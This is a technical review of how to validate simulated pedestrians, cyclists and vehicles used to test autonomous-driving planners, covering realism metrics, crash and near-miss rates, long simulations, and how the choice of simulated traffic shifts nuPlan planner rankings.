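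The timing of a crossing can reveal more than the decision whether to cross. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* analysed 7,200 trials in which 60 people crossed a virtual road. When a car was yielding, crossing times had two peaks, because some people went early and others waited until the car had almost stopped. Of the more complex model variants tested, only those that combined two mechanisms reproduced both peaks. One mechanism estimates the car's motion from noisy vision, and the other gathers evidence until there is enough to act on. Comparing average crossing times would miss the two peaks, since an agent that always crossed midway between them could match the human average.

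Drivers' yielding needs its own test, using human data from the place being simulated. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* predicts when drivers on a five-lane road will yield to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. They are likely to yield if they are at least 9.5 seconds away when "ePolice" traffic enforcement is present, or at least 13.5 seconds away when it is not. A simulated driver that matches one of these figures would be wrong on a similar road with different enforcement, let alone in another country.

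Replayed pedestrians, like those in the nuPlan benchmark that Karnchanachari and colleagues describe, fail all tests of yielding cues.

### Why vehicle measures fit pedestrians and cyclists badly

The Waymo realism score treats pedestrians much like cars, although several of its features mean little for someone on foot. A pedestrian who starts on the pavement counts as off-road from the beginning, so every rollout matches the log on this feature, even if the simulated pedestrian then wanders into traffic. The distance to the road edge is more useful, but it doesn't show whether someone uses a zebra crossing or crosses 20 m further along.

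Speed has a similar problem, because with bins 2.5 m/s wide, as in the earlier worked example, a pedestrian standing still and one walking briskly fall into the same bin. The time-to-collision and red-light features now exclude pedestrians and cyclists.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless provide a rare set of results for pedestrians and cyclists alone. They simulated everyone in the scene but scored only these two groups:

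| Agents | Realism score | Motion | Interaction | Map | Closest rollout to the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.648 | 0.242 | 0.683 | 0.835 | 7.71 m |
| Self-play kept close to a cloned human policy | 0.668 | 0.285 | 0.700 | 0.847 | 7.01 m |
| SPACeR, self-play kept close to a next-token model | 0.729 | 0.413 | 0.762 | 0.866 | 2.07 m |

SPACeR is clearly better than both baselines. Most of its success comes from the term that keeps its agents close to the next-token model, since its score fell to 0.607 without that term. Chang and colleagues scored the leading imitation models only on vehicles, so although the comparison shows that SPACeR improves on other forms of self-play, it doesn't show that SPACeR's pedestrians are the most realistic available.

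The map scores show how little the vehicle measures test pedestrian behaviour. If a person walked at 1.4 m/s for eight seconds, a simulated copy that never moved would be 5.7 m away on average. Even the closest rollouts from self-play alone were 7.71 m from the log. That figure includes cyclists, who move faster, but many of these agents must still have strayed far from their logged positions. Their map score was nevertheless 0.835. The 2025 weights reproduce all three overall scores. Under those weights, the map features carry 35% of the weight but supplied only 0.011 of SPACeR's 0.081 lead over self-play alone.

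The SPACeR paper says that pedestrians and cyclists score 0.1 lower than vehicles, but its tables give almost equal scores of 0.729 and 0.741. These scores don't show that SPACeR's pedestrians are nearly as realistic as its cars, because the features being scored suit pedestrians much less well. Chang and colleagues note that the score doesn't measure whether pedestrians keep to pavements or use crossings.

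A tester could add these measures to the tests of gaps and yielding cues:

- **Pavements and crossings.** Compare the share of walking time that people and agents spend on the pavement, and the share of road crossings that they make at a marked crossing.
- **Groups.** Find pairs who walk close together in the log, and measure how often both step into the road within a second of each other. Simulated pairs that split up at the kerb would give a planner the wrong problem.
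- **Cyclists.** Score them separately from pedestrians, and compare how far they ride from the kerb and from passing or parked cars. Cyclists share the road with cars but can slip through gaps that a car cannot.

### Pedestrian models compared with people

A few researchers have compared complete pedestrian models with observed behaviour. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, used recordings of a zebra crossing in Leeds. They wanted encounters involving just one pedestrian and one driver, and only 34 of the 311 pedestrians walking in the chosen direction met all their conditions.

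Their simulated pedestrian and driver learned by trial and error, with rewards for getting across quickly and penalties for collisions. Some versions also had human limitations. Visual limits made their estimates of each other's position uncertain, and motor limits made changes of speed gradual or tiring. The comparison also included behaviour cloning, trained on the same 34 encounters:

| Model | Mismatch with people (lower is better) | Average distance from the log |
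|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 m |
| No human limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m |
| Visual limits | 3.28 | 4.60 m |
| Motor limits | 3.19 | 5.61 m |
| Both | 2.42 | 2.87 m |

Individual behaviours explain these figures. Without motor limits, simulated pedestrians hurried across and always went first, so drivers never had to yield. The cloned agents matched the distances between pedestrian and car quite well, but not people's walking speeds. The cloned driver also didn't slow down properly on the approach, and in one encounter it stopped after passing the crossing. Only the version with both limits reproduced all three kinds of encounter: the driver going first, the driver yielding, and the pedestrian crossing without needing the driver to yield. But it usually had the pedestrian go first in encounters where the real driver had gone first.

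The study has two weaknesses as a validation. Wang, Dogar and Markkula tuned the human limits to the same 34 encounters they used for the comparison, so it isn't known how well the model would do at another crossing. They also reversed Waymo's calculation by fitting a density to the recorded values and looking up the simulated ones in it. Agents that always walked at the most common human speed would therefore get the best possible result for speed, even though real people's speeds vary.

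A later study covers more behaviours but compares them with human behaviour more loosely. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) checks a simulated pedestrian against ten known regularities. These include the effects of gap length, speed and yielding, and hesitating at the kerb, turning back, and crossing lane by lane in heavy traffic. The model's behaviour generally changed in the same direction as people's. For example, each step from light to medium to heavy traffic multiplied the simulated pedestrian's odds of hesitating by 11.7 and of turning back by 2.8.

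Such tests are easier to pass than they sound. Almost any agent that waits for cars to pass will hesitate more in heavy traffic, and matching the direction of an effect doesn't show that its size is realistic. Vehicles hit this pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings. The rate for the standard pedestrian in CARLA, the simulator used, was 23.3%, but both rates are far higher than the risk people face when crossing real roads. The vehicles didn't give way to pedestrians in training, which made the task harder than at most real crossings.

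The test for impatience has a more basic flaw. Wang, Ebel and colleagues repeatedly offered the pedestrian a gap that it had initially refused, and treated the rising share of trials in which it had accepted as a sign of impatience. But that share is cumulative, so it cannot fall. An agent with a constant 20% chance of accepting each gap would have crossed in 20% of trials after one gap, 36% after two and 49% after three, with no change in its patience. The test should instead measure the share of pedestrians still waiting who accept the next gap, which stays at 20% for this agent and should rise for an impatient one.

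The model leaves out traffic signals, groups of pedestrians, and people who cross outside marked crossings. A planner has to deal with all of these in a city, so testers can't assume that the results carry over to ordinary streets.

### Asking people whether traffic looks human

Human judges can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, such as a pedestrian who turns on the spot for no reason. The highway-merging and ReactDrive studies discussed earlier both used human judges.

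ReactDrive's judges compared simulators with one another. A test of realism should also include clips of recorded traffic, drawn in the same style, and collect enough judgements. The viewers of the highway merges were right 55.7% of the time, and it takes about 300 independent judgements to distinguish that from guessing at the 5% level. Several answers from the same viewer aren't fully independent. Viewers may also fail to tell the difference because of their viewpoint. From above, a gap of 1.5 seconds looks much like one of 2 seconds, though it would feel different to the driver.

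Letting people drive among the agents solves that problem, but their expectations affect how they drive. Unni and colleagues told 13 drivers in a simulator that the yellow cars were autonomous and cautious and that people drove the others, although all the cars behaved identically. The drivers left about the same safety margin for both, but the gaps they accepted varied less in front of the supposedly autonomous cars. The researchers could predict from brain activity alone, with 67.2% accuracy, which kind of car a driver had turned in front of. Participants in a realism test therefore shouldn't be able to guess from labels, colours or instructions which road users are simulated.

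Even a careful viewer can't tell from one clip whether a behaviour happens too often or too rarely. In the gap-acceptance example, 5% of people stepped out in front of a car two seconds away, compared with 20% of Simulator B's pedestrians. A clip of one such simulated pedestrian looks human because some people do step out then. You would have to count many crossings to find the difference.

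## Checking near misses, crashes and long simulations

Crashes are much rarer than risky crossings, so testers need far more driving to check whether simulated crashes happen as often as real ones. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for drivers across the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Waymo's 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds add up to 574 hours. If each recording showed ten vehicles averaging 10 m/s, the vehicles would cover about 207,000 km in total. At those rates, the expected number of crashes in the entire dataset would be between about 0.25 and 8.

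A simulator that matches ordinary speeds, gaps and turns can therefore get a good Waymo realism score even if its crash rate is wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose simulated drivers crash in one of every 1,000 eight-second rollouts. At 10 m/s a rollout covers 80 m, so they crash once every 80 km, 10,000 times as often as American drivers. Compared with drivers who never crash, they score about 0.001 lower on the collision component and 0.00025 lower overall. The overall difference is smaller than the error bar of ±0.0003 calculated earlier for the difference between two related models.

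### How many kilometres a crash rate needs

If crashes happen independently, a count of $n$ crashes has a standard error of about $\sqrt n$. To estimate the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester needs

$$\frac{1.96}{\sqrt n}=0.2,\qquad n=\left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 96.$$

At one crash per million kilometres, it takes about 96 million km of driving to observe 96 crashes. At 10 m/s that is 2.7 million hours, or 1.2 billion eight-second rollouts. Showing only that the rate is below one per million km takes much less driving. Three million km without a crash is enough, because the chance of that would be $e^{-3}$, or 5%, if the true rate were one per million km.

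A tester can use every vehicle's kilometres to calculate the crash rate of simulated traffic, but only the ego vehicle's kilometres to calculate a planner's crash rate.

Testers can reduce the driving needed by making dangerous situations more frequent. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, from 2021, did this in simulated highway traffic. Surrounding drivers made dangerous manoeuvres more often than people do, and the calculation gave each result less weight to compensate. This cut the driving needed by several orders of magnitude. However, the weights depend on knowing how often people make each manoeuvre. If the traffic model overestimates the frequency of sudden cut-ins by a factor of ten, the estimated crash rate will be precise but wrong.

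### Comparing simulated crashes with real ones

NeuralNDE, the simulator described in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, is unusual because its developers compared its crashes with real ones. They modelled a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that had the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the traffic, and police reports described the crashes from 2016 to 2020. In about 15,000 hours of simulation, vehicles crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 times in reality.

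This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers tuned the simulator to produce it. At each step, a neural network proposes where every vehicle will be 0.4 seconds later. If two vehicles would overlap, the program accepts the crash with a certain probability. Otherwise a second network steers them apart. The developers began with a guess for the acceptance probability, ran the simulation and updated the guess:

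$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\times\frac{\text{real crash rate}}{\text{simulated crash rate}}.$$

For example, if a probability of 0.10 produced 5 crashes per 10,000 km, the next value would be $0.10\times1.21/5\approx0.024$. The researchers repeated this until the simulated and real crash rates matched, then adjusted the probability for each type of crash. If rear-end crashes made up 20% of simulated crashes but 40% of real ones, their acceptance probability would double.

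| What the developers compared | Did they tune the simulator to match it? |
|---|---|
| Crash rate | Yes |
| Mix of crash types | Yes |
| Crash severity, from the change in speed at impact | Not directly, though it depends on the crash type |
| Distances between vehicles less than 10 m apart | No, but the network learned from traffic at the same roundabout |
| Time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it | No, but the network learned from traffic at the same roundabout |

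The last three rows are better evidence, and NeuralNDE came close to the real distributions on all of them. The distance comparison is a fairly easy test, since cars queuing normally at a roundabout are often less than 10 m apart. The severity comparison is also flawed, because the simulator counts any overlap between two outlines as a crash, while police reports leave out bumps that nobody reported.

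None of this shows what would happen if a planner drove one of the cars. The developers chose the acceptance probabilities for traffic made up entirely of simulated humans. If a planner often pulled out in front of other cars, the second network might steer those cars out of the way nearly every time, which would make the planner look safer than it is.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which generates crashes for testing planners, and compares the simulated drivers' reaction times and braking with those of drivers in real crashes. This checks whether simulated drivers get into crashes the way people do. It can't show whether crashes happen at a realistic rate, because CrashSim produces them on purpose.

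*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* measured the severity of simulated at-fault crashes. Among agents trained by self-play alone, 23.3% of these crashes changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), above which serious injury becomes much more likely. Among agents that also learned from a little human driving, the figure was 2.0%. That is only about one of their 62 crashes, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but the difference between the groups is too large to be chance. The study didn't compare either group with human crashes.

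### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so testers can compare them using far less driving. *Ozone* (2026), which describes a platform for transport research, lists the usual measures, including time to collision and these two:

- **Post-encroachment time** is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If the ego vehicle turns left and clears the oncoming lane 1.2 seconds before the oncoming car gets there, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds.
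- **Deceleration rate to avoid a crash** is how hard the following driver must brake. For a closing speed $\Delta v$ and a gap $s$, it is $\Delta v^2/2s$.

Two situations with the same time to collision can require different braking. A car closing at 5 m/s from 20 m away and one closing at 10 m/s from 40 m away both have a time to collision of four seconds, but to avoid a crash the first must brake at 0.6 m/s² and the second at 1.25 m/s².

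Neither time to collision nor required braking measures the danger of following too closely. Suppose one car follows another at a distance of 5 m, both travelling at 10 m/s. The gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite and the required braking is zero. But if the leader brakes to a stop and the follower brakes equally hard one second later, the follower needs 10 m more road to stop than the leader does. The gap is only 5 m, so it hits the leader.

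*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a measure for this blind region and tests it by copying a simulated scene, making the lead vehicle brake in the copy and recording the smallest gap. It ran 4,200 copies from 700 scenes. In a pilot run with the Intelligent Driver Model's default settings, no copy ended in a collision because the default driver keeps a large gap, so the main experiment used drivers ranging from timid to aggressive. Testers could also use this method to check realism by starting copies from both recorded and simulated moments and comparing how often a sudden stop would cause a crash.

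Near-miss measures are also poor indicators of how severe a crash would be. *Complete Street Design informed by Multi-Agent Simulation* (2026) adds an estimate of collision energy, which distinguishes a near miss between a car and a pedestrian from one between two cars, even when the time to collision is the same.

Whether near misses predict crashes depends on what happens next:

$$\text{crash rate}=\text{near-miss rate}\times\text{share of near misses that end in a crash}.$$

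Suppose human drivers have ten near misses per 1,000 km and one in 10,000 of these ends in a crash, so they crash once per million kilometres. A simulator could have exactly the same near misses but crash 100 times as often if one in 100 ends in a crash, or never crash if its drivers always brake in time.

A near-miss rate is therefore a good guide to a crash rate only under three conditions. First, the measure has to suit the type of crash. Post-encroachment time at a junction, for example, is little use for predicting rear-end crashes on the approach road. Second, the share of near misses that end in a crash has to be stable from place to place. Testers can check this by estimating the share at some sites and using it to predict recorded crashes at others. Third, simulated drivers have to fail to avoid crashes about as often as people do, and for similar reasons. This condition is the hardest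 to establish, and the tests of reaction times and braking described earlier help more than counting near misses does.

### Crashes that no human driver would have

Current learned agents crash far too often. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* puts the collision rate of the best 2024 Waymo challenge entries at about 4%, although the data contain almost no real collisions once label errors are excluded. If each road user covers 80 m in a rollout, 4% is one collision every 2 km. This estimate is rough because many road users are slower or parked, but no plausible correction would bring it near the human rate.

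Suppose a developer tests two planners among such agents. Planner A causes a crash in 0.1% of rollouts and planner B in 0.2%, and simulated agents crash into each of them in another 4%:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes caused by the planner | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Crashes caused by simulated agents | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| All crashes | 4.1% | 4.2% |

Planner B is twice as dangerous, but its total is only 2% higher. Planner A's total is 41 times the rate at which it causes crashes. The extra crashes also make the comparison much noisier. For a difference of 0.1 percentage points to reach the 5% significance level, each planner needs about

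$$N=\frac{1.96^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_B-p_A)^2}$$

independent rollouts. This gives about 11,500 without the agents' crashes and 306,000 with them.

Someone also has to work out which crashes matter. In 10,000 rollouts, planner A would be in 410 crashes and cause ten of them. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* likewise argues that if one scenario in ten contains unintended behaviour, engineers will spend much of their time separating real failures from simulator faults.

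Sorting crashes by fault helps a great deal. Li and colleagues found that letting the replayed cars brake removed most of the crashes that weren't the planner's fault, but changed at-fault crashes by only 0.04 per episode (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). The planners hadn't provoked most of the rear-end crashes by braking suddenly. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds in only 6% of the not-at-fault vehicle collisions under replay.

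Fault rules can miss unrealistic behavior by simulated cars. If a simulated car stops for no visible reason, as CAT-K's did in the scene from Wang and colleagues, and the planner hits it from behind, the planner is at fault under most rules. Two simulated cars can also crash into each other and block the road, creating a hazard that real traffic would rarely produce.

Self-play can produce agents that crash much less. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, SMART collided in 6.1% of cases when it controlled every road user, compared with 0.2% for self-play agents that had also learned from 30 minutes of human driving. Part of that gap may come from the simulator, because SMART left the road in 53.5% of cases there, while Wang and colleagues measured only 12.5% with Waymo's metrics. If each road user covers 80 m, a 0.2% rate is about one collision every 40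 km, so the self-play agents still crash far more often than people.

### Running the simulation for longer

Eight seconds is too short for many situations a planner has to handle. In the left turn, a cautious planner might wait 20 seconds for a gap. The Waymo challenge leaves out road users who enter after the simulation starts, so no more oncoming cars would come once the first few had passed. A planner that waited would then turn across an empty road.

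Montali and colleagues left out arrivals and departures to keep the first challenge simple. They acknowledge that planners need to be careful where their view is blocked, because a new road user could appear. They suggest measuring how many road users appear and disappear, and how far from the ego vehicle this happens.

Small errors also have more time to grow. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 10 m/s drifts a further 0.1° off its heading every second and never corrects this. After eight seconds it is about 0.6 m to one side and probably still in its lane, but after 60 seconds it is 31 m away. Good agents steer back towards their lane, but an eight-second test can't show how well they recover from errors that take longer to build up.

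Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, compared learned agents with SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator based on hand-written rules. Liang converted Waymo's maps into SUMO's road networks, chose a route for each vehicle, and added rules for cases that SUMO handles badly, such as parked cars. The long test lasted 60 seconds:

| Simulator | Realism score (2024 rules) | Collision rate, 60 s | Off-road rate, 60 s |
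|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

SUMO had the lowest realism score, and even its closest rollout was 5.83 m from the log on average, compared with 1.54 m for SMART. But SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while SMART has about 8 million. SUMO was also far more stable than TrafficBots V1.5 over 60 seconds, so the ranking of two simulators in a short test can reverse in a longer one.

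Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long periods than the learned simulators. The comparison with SMART only partly supports this, because SUMO's vehicles left the road less often but collided slightly more often. SUMO's low off-road rate comes partly from its design, which confines most vehicles to a network of lanes. That design also prevents SUMO from simulating three-point turns or pedestrians who cross wherever they like.

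The collision rates themselves are hard to interpret, because Liang doesn't explain what they are percentages of. If the eight-second risk of 5.5% that Wang and colleagues measured for SMART stayed constant, the figure after 60 seconds would be

$$1-(1-0.055)^{60/8}\approx 35\%,$$

about 100 times the rate that Liang reports. Liang must have counted collisions differently, so the figures are useful for comparing the three simulators but not for estimating how often they crash. Liang also shows SMART failing in a way that an eight-second test would miss. About 50 seconds into one simulation, cars turning left at a large junction failed to yield to oncoming traffic, and several collided.

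### When the roads empty

Xiao and colleagues studied simulations that new road users can enter. Their simulator, RosettaSim, first moves the road users already present. It then adds new ones one at a time, setting the type, position and heading of each, and determines when to stop. They ran 31-second simulations with RosettaSim, with InfGen, which also adds road users, and with SMART and CAT-K, which don't.

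They scored behaviour by comparing each stretch of simulation with similar recorded scenes, and traffic flow by comparing the numbers entering and leaving with those in the logs. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stops a simulator from making up for a poor result on one with a good result on the other:

| Simulator | Adds road users | Behaviour | Interaction (part of behaviour) | Traffic flow | Overall |
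|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | No | 0.760 | 0.828 | 0.718 | 0.738 |
| CAT-K | No | 0.758 | 0.826 | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| RosettaSim | Yes | 0.741 | 0.766 | 0.785 | 0.762 |
| InfGen | Yes | 0.697 | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.729 |

SMART and CAT-K have the best behaviour scores. Xiao and colleagues argue that these scores are misleading because the simulated roads empty as vehicles leave, so there are fewer chances to collide. The effect could be large, since a drop from 30 road users to eight reduces the number of pairs that could collide from 435 to 28.

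The argument is plausible, but the results don't prove it, because the simulators differ in more than the number of road users. RosettaSim doesn't predict a new arrival's speed, and a car that enters too slowly could cause collisions unrelated to traffic density. Running RosettaSim with arrivals switched off would help to separate the two explanations. If its interaction score rose to SMART's level even among the road users present from the start, either emptier roads or badly placed arrivals would explain the difference. Comparing collisions at equal traffic density would then show which explanation is correct.

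The traffic-flow score is also more lenient than it looks. SMART and CAT-K add no road users, yet both score 0.686 for the number entering, so a simulator that adds none can still score about 0.69. RosettaSim scores 0.787.

Adding new vehicles is easier when the simulation covers one fixed place. In NeuralNDE, vehicles enter each lane of the roundabout at random, at an average rate measured from the recordings, and leave at the exits. This lets a simulation run for an hour, unless a crash ends it early. A simulator that follows an ego vehicle across a city also has to decide which road users are already present in each new area the vehicle reaches.

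Testers can look for accumulating errors and emptying roads by splitting a long run into eight-second windows. For each window, they can plot the number of road users, the collisions per kilometre driven and the share of vehicles off the road. If collisions per kilometre rise while the number of road users stays steady, errors are probably accumulating. If both fall, the simulation may look safer only because fewer road users remain to collide with.

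## Measuring how the choice of agents changes planner results

A tester can measure how much planners' scores and rankings depend on the simulated agents by running the same planners in the same scenes with log replay, then IDM cars, then learned agents. Any change in the scores or rankings must come from the agents, though the experiment can't show which agents are realistic.

### How nuPlan and NAVSIM score a planner

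In the nuPlan benchmark, a planner drives the ego vehicle for 15 seconds per scene. The planner's *closed-loop score* for a scene is a weighted average of scores for progress, time to collision, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. It drops to zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. The benchmark reports the average over all scenes on a scale from 0 to 100.

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark for planners that work from camera images. It uses a close relative called the PDM score:

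$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is 0 if the planner causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the ego vehicle leaves the road and 1 otherwise. EP is the ego vehicle's progress as a share of the progress a strong rule-based planner could safely make. TTC and C are scores for time to collision and comfort.

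Suppose a planner making the left turn waits a little too long and covers 80% of the possible distance, with full marks for everything else. Its score is $(4+5+2)/12=0.92$. If it turns into the oncoming car instead, it gets 0. An average over many scenes therefore depends mainly on how often the planner fails badly.

NAVSIM takes one four-second plan from the planner and carries it out, so the planner can't react to anything that happens during those four seconds. In the 2024 version, the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

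### Comparing two rankings

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. With $n$ planners and $d_i$ the difference between planner $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Peng and colleagues ran eight planners in nuPlan with IDM cars and again in nuPlan-R, which replaces those cars with their diffusion agents. These are the five that scored highest with IDM cars on Test14-hard, a set of difficult scenes:

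| Planner | Score with IDM cars | Rank | Score in nuPlan-R | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.07 | 1 | 67.44 | 3 | 4 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 2 | 67.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 3 | 75.70 | 1 | 4 |
| IDM planner | 62.26 | 4 | 57.49 | 5 | 1 |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 5 | 73.41 | 2 | 9 |

PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that briefly simulates driving along the centre of its lane at several speeds and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid adds a learned forecast to PDM-Closed. The IDM planner drives the ego vehicle with the car-following formula. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner are neural networks trained to imitate human drivers.

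The squared differences add up to 22, so $\rho=1-132/120=-0.10$. Knowing the order with IDM cars would tell you nothing about the order in nuPlan-R.

$\rho$ rises to 0.71 with all eight planners, because the three weakest stay at the bottom in both tests. Adding more weak planners would raise it further. A high correlation across a wide range of planners is therefore poor evidence that a test can tell the best few apart, which is usually what a developer needs it to do.

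The effect of the choice of agents also depends on the scenes. On Test14-random, which samples ordinary scenes, the same eight planners ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic.

### Replacing IDM cars with SMART

Hagedorn and colleagues ran a similar experiment in October 2025 with the next-token model SMART as the traffic. They count 14 planners, one of which is a replay of the recorded human drive. They used 1,090 scenes from a general set called Val14 and 280 from Test14-hard. These are some of the results:

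| Planner | Type | Val14, IDM cars | Val14, SMART | Hard, IDM cars | Hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO | Imitation with rules | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
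| Recorded human drive | Replay | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

Nearly every score fell when SMART replaced the IDM cars. On Val14, the planners trained purely by imitation lost an average of 5.2 points, while the rule-based ones lost 2.0. On the hard scenes, the rule-based planners lost more, averaging 4.5 points compared with 2.8 for the imitation planners. The rule-based averages come from only two planners, so they are weak evidence about rule-based planning in general.

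In Hagedorn and colleagues' main results, planners rank almost the same in IDM traffic as in the other kind of traffic tested. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the rounded scores for the 13 actual planners, is 0.99 on Val14 and 0.98 on the hard scenes, and no planner moves by more than one place. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that IDM traffic distorts planner rankings.

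The ranking did change in 30 lane-change scenes, especially in the ten with the densest traffic, where the correlation was only 0.44. The planner DTPP fell from 73 points to 24, and from second place to ninth. But with ten scenes, one extra crash can lower a planner's score by up to ten points, so this ranking is unreliable.

Sampling error matters on the hard set too. A planner that scores 0 in a quarter of the scenes and 90 in the rest averages 67.5, with a standard deviation of 39. With 280 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for that average is about ±4.6 points. The interval for a scene-by-scene difference should be narrower, but a change of two or three points for one planner could still be due to chance.

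The average score can also stay the same while scores for particular scenarios change a lot. The IDM planner scored 77 on Val14 with both IDM and SMART traffic. But switching from IDM to SMART traffic lowered its score by 15.7 points in scenes with many vehicles nearby, and raised it by 12.1 at pick-up and drop-off areas and by 9.2 in lane changes. The lane-change gain is probably because SMART's cars respond to vehicles in the next lane and IDM cars don't. For a developer who cares about one manoeuvre, the scores for that manoeuvre are more useful than the average.

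The evidence for SMART's realism is also indirect. Hagedorn and colleagues cite its Waymo realism score of 0.76, but that score is for a version trained on Waymo's data and run with varied rollouts. For the planner tests, they trained SMART on nuPlan data and made it always choose its most likely movement, so that every run would give the same result. This removes less common behavior, so if 30% of drivers in a situation would let the ego vehicle turn and the rest would not, the simulated drivers never let it turn.

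### Why nuPlan-R gives a different answer

PlanTF gained 13 points on the hard scenes when Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM cars, and lost one when Hagedorn and colleagues did. Both teams used learned agents and describe their traffic as more realistic. Log replay helps to explain the difference. *Driving is a Game* gives scores for the same planners with replayed traffic and with SMART:

| Planner, hard scenes | Log replay | nuPlan-R | IDM cars | SMART |
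|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 75.99 | 75.70 | 68.83 | 63.09 |
| PlanTF | 69.70 | 73.41 | 60.34 | 57.50 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 65.99 | 67.44 | 76.07 | 72.15 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.08 | 67.33 | 75.19 | 73.99 |

The first and last columns of scores come from *Driving is a Game* and the middle two from Peng and colleagues. Combining them is reasonable for these planners because the two papers' scores with IDM cars differ by at most 1.3 points. Scores for other planners can differ more between papers. With IDM cars, DTPP scored 47 in Hagedorn and colleagues' runs and 63.66 in *Driving is a Game*, a bigger gap than most of the effects of changing the traffic.

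nuPlan-R evidently affects planners much as log replay does. These four planners' scores with nuPlan-R differ by an average of 1.9 points from their scores with log replay and 9.1 points from their scores with IDM cars. The planners also rank in the same order with nuPlan-R as with log replay.

Its design makes this likely. Only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle use the diffusion model, while the rest replay the log. The model also receives a goal for each vehicle it controls, probably that vehicle's recorded destination. SMART's cars have no such goal and can turn off or stop where the recorded car drove on.

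The recorded human drive supports this explanation. On the hard scenes, its score rose from 68.80 with IDM cars to 85.85 in nuPlan-R, but fell from 69 to 64 with SMART. A replayed car can't react, so if an oncoming driver makes a different but equally human choice, the replayed car may hit them. Its high score in nuPlan-R therefore shows that the surrounding traffic repeats the log, which doesn't make that traffic more realistic.

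Replayed traffic favours planners that drive like the recorded driver, which is what imitation learning trains them to do. PDM-Closed follows the centre of its lane and sets its own speed, so it meets replayed cars in situations that did not occur in the log.

The choice of scenes also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage. Test14-hard contains the 20 scenes of each type, out of 100, where PDM-Closed scored lowest. PlanTF's scores played no part in the selection. Test14-hard is therefore a poor test of which planner is better. On the randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of PlanTF in nuPlan-R, by 90.62 to 84.98.

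Even on the hard scenes, the two planners avoided major failures about equally often, so the reversal reflects how well they drove otherwise. Peng and colleagues report that PDM-Closed scored above zero in 80.88% of scenes and PlanTF in 79.41%. A score above zero means that the planner avoided a major failure, such as causing a serious collision or leaving the road. PlanTF scored above 0.5 on every main metric in 67.28% of scenes, compared with 46.69% for PDM-Closed.

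### Do planners gain from resembling the agents?

A planner might also do well because it resembles the simulated agents. If both learned from the same recordings, the planner may predict the agents better than it would predict real drivers.

The published results don't show that learned planners do better with agents that share their network design or training data. Diffusion Planner and the nuPlan-R agents both use a diffusion transformer, but PlanTF, which has a different design, gained nearly twice as much with those agents on the hard scenes. SMART and the imitation-trained planners all learned from nuPlan recordings, but most of those planners did worse with SMART agents. Closeness to the log explains both results better.

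*Driving is a Game* gives clearer evidence that planners benefit from being matched to IDM cars. The planner it introduces predicts other drivers with a network trained on human driving. IDM cars don't drive like people, so its developers added a filter that assumes everyone keeps a constant velocity, which is closer to how IDM cars behave. With IDM traffic, the filter raised the score on the hard scenes from 79.57 to 83.00. PDM-Closed also relies on constant-velocity predictions, so some of its advantage in IDM traffic may come from the same match.

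CaRL's results are harder to interpret. It learned to drive among IDM cars, and its score in the densest lane-change scenes fell from 66 to 29 when SMART replaced them. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the drop to this training. But the scores of several planners that hadn't trained this way fell further, and CaRL scored higher with SMART than with IDM in light and medium traffic.

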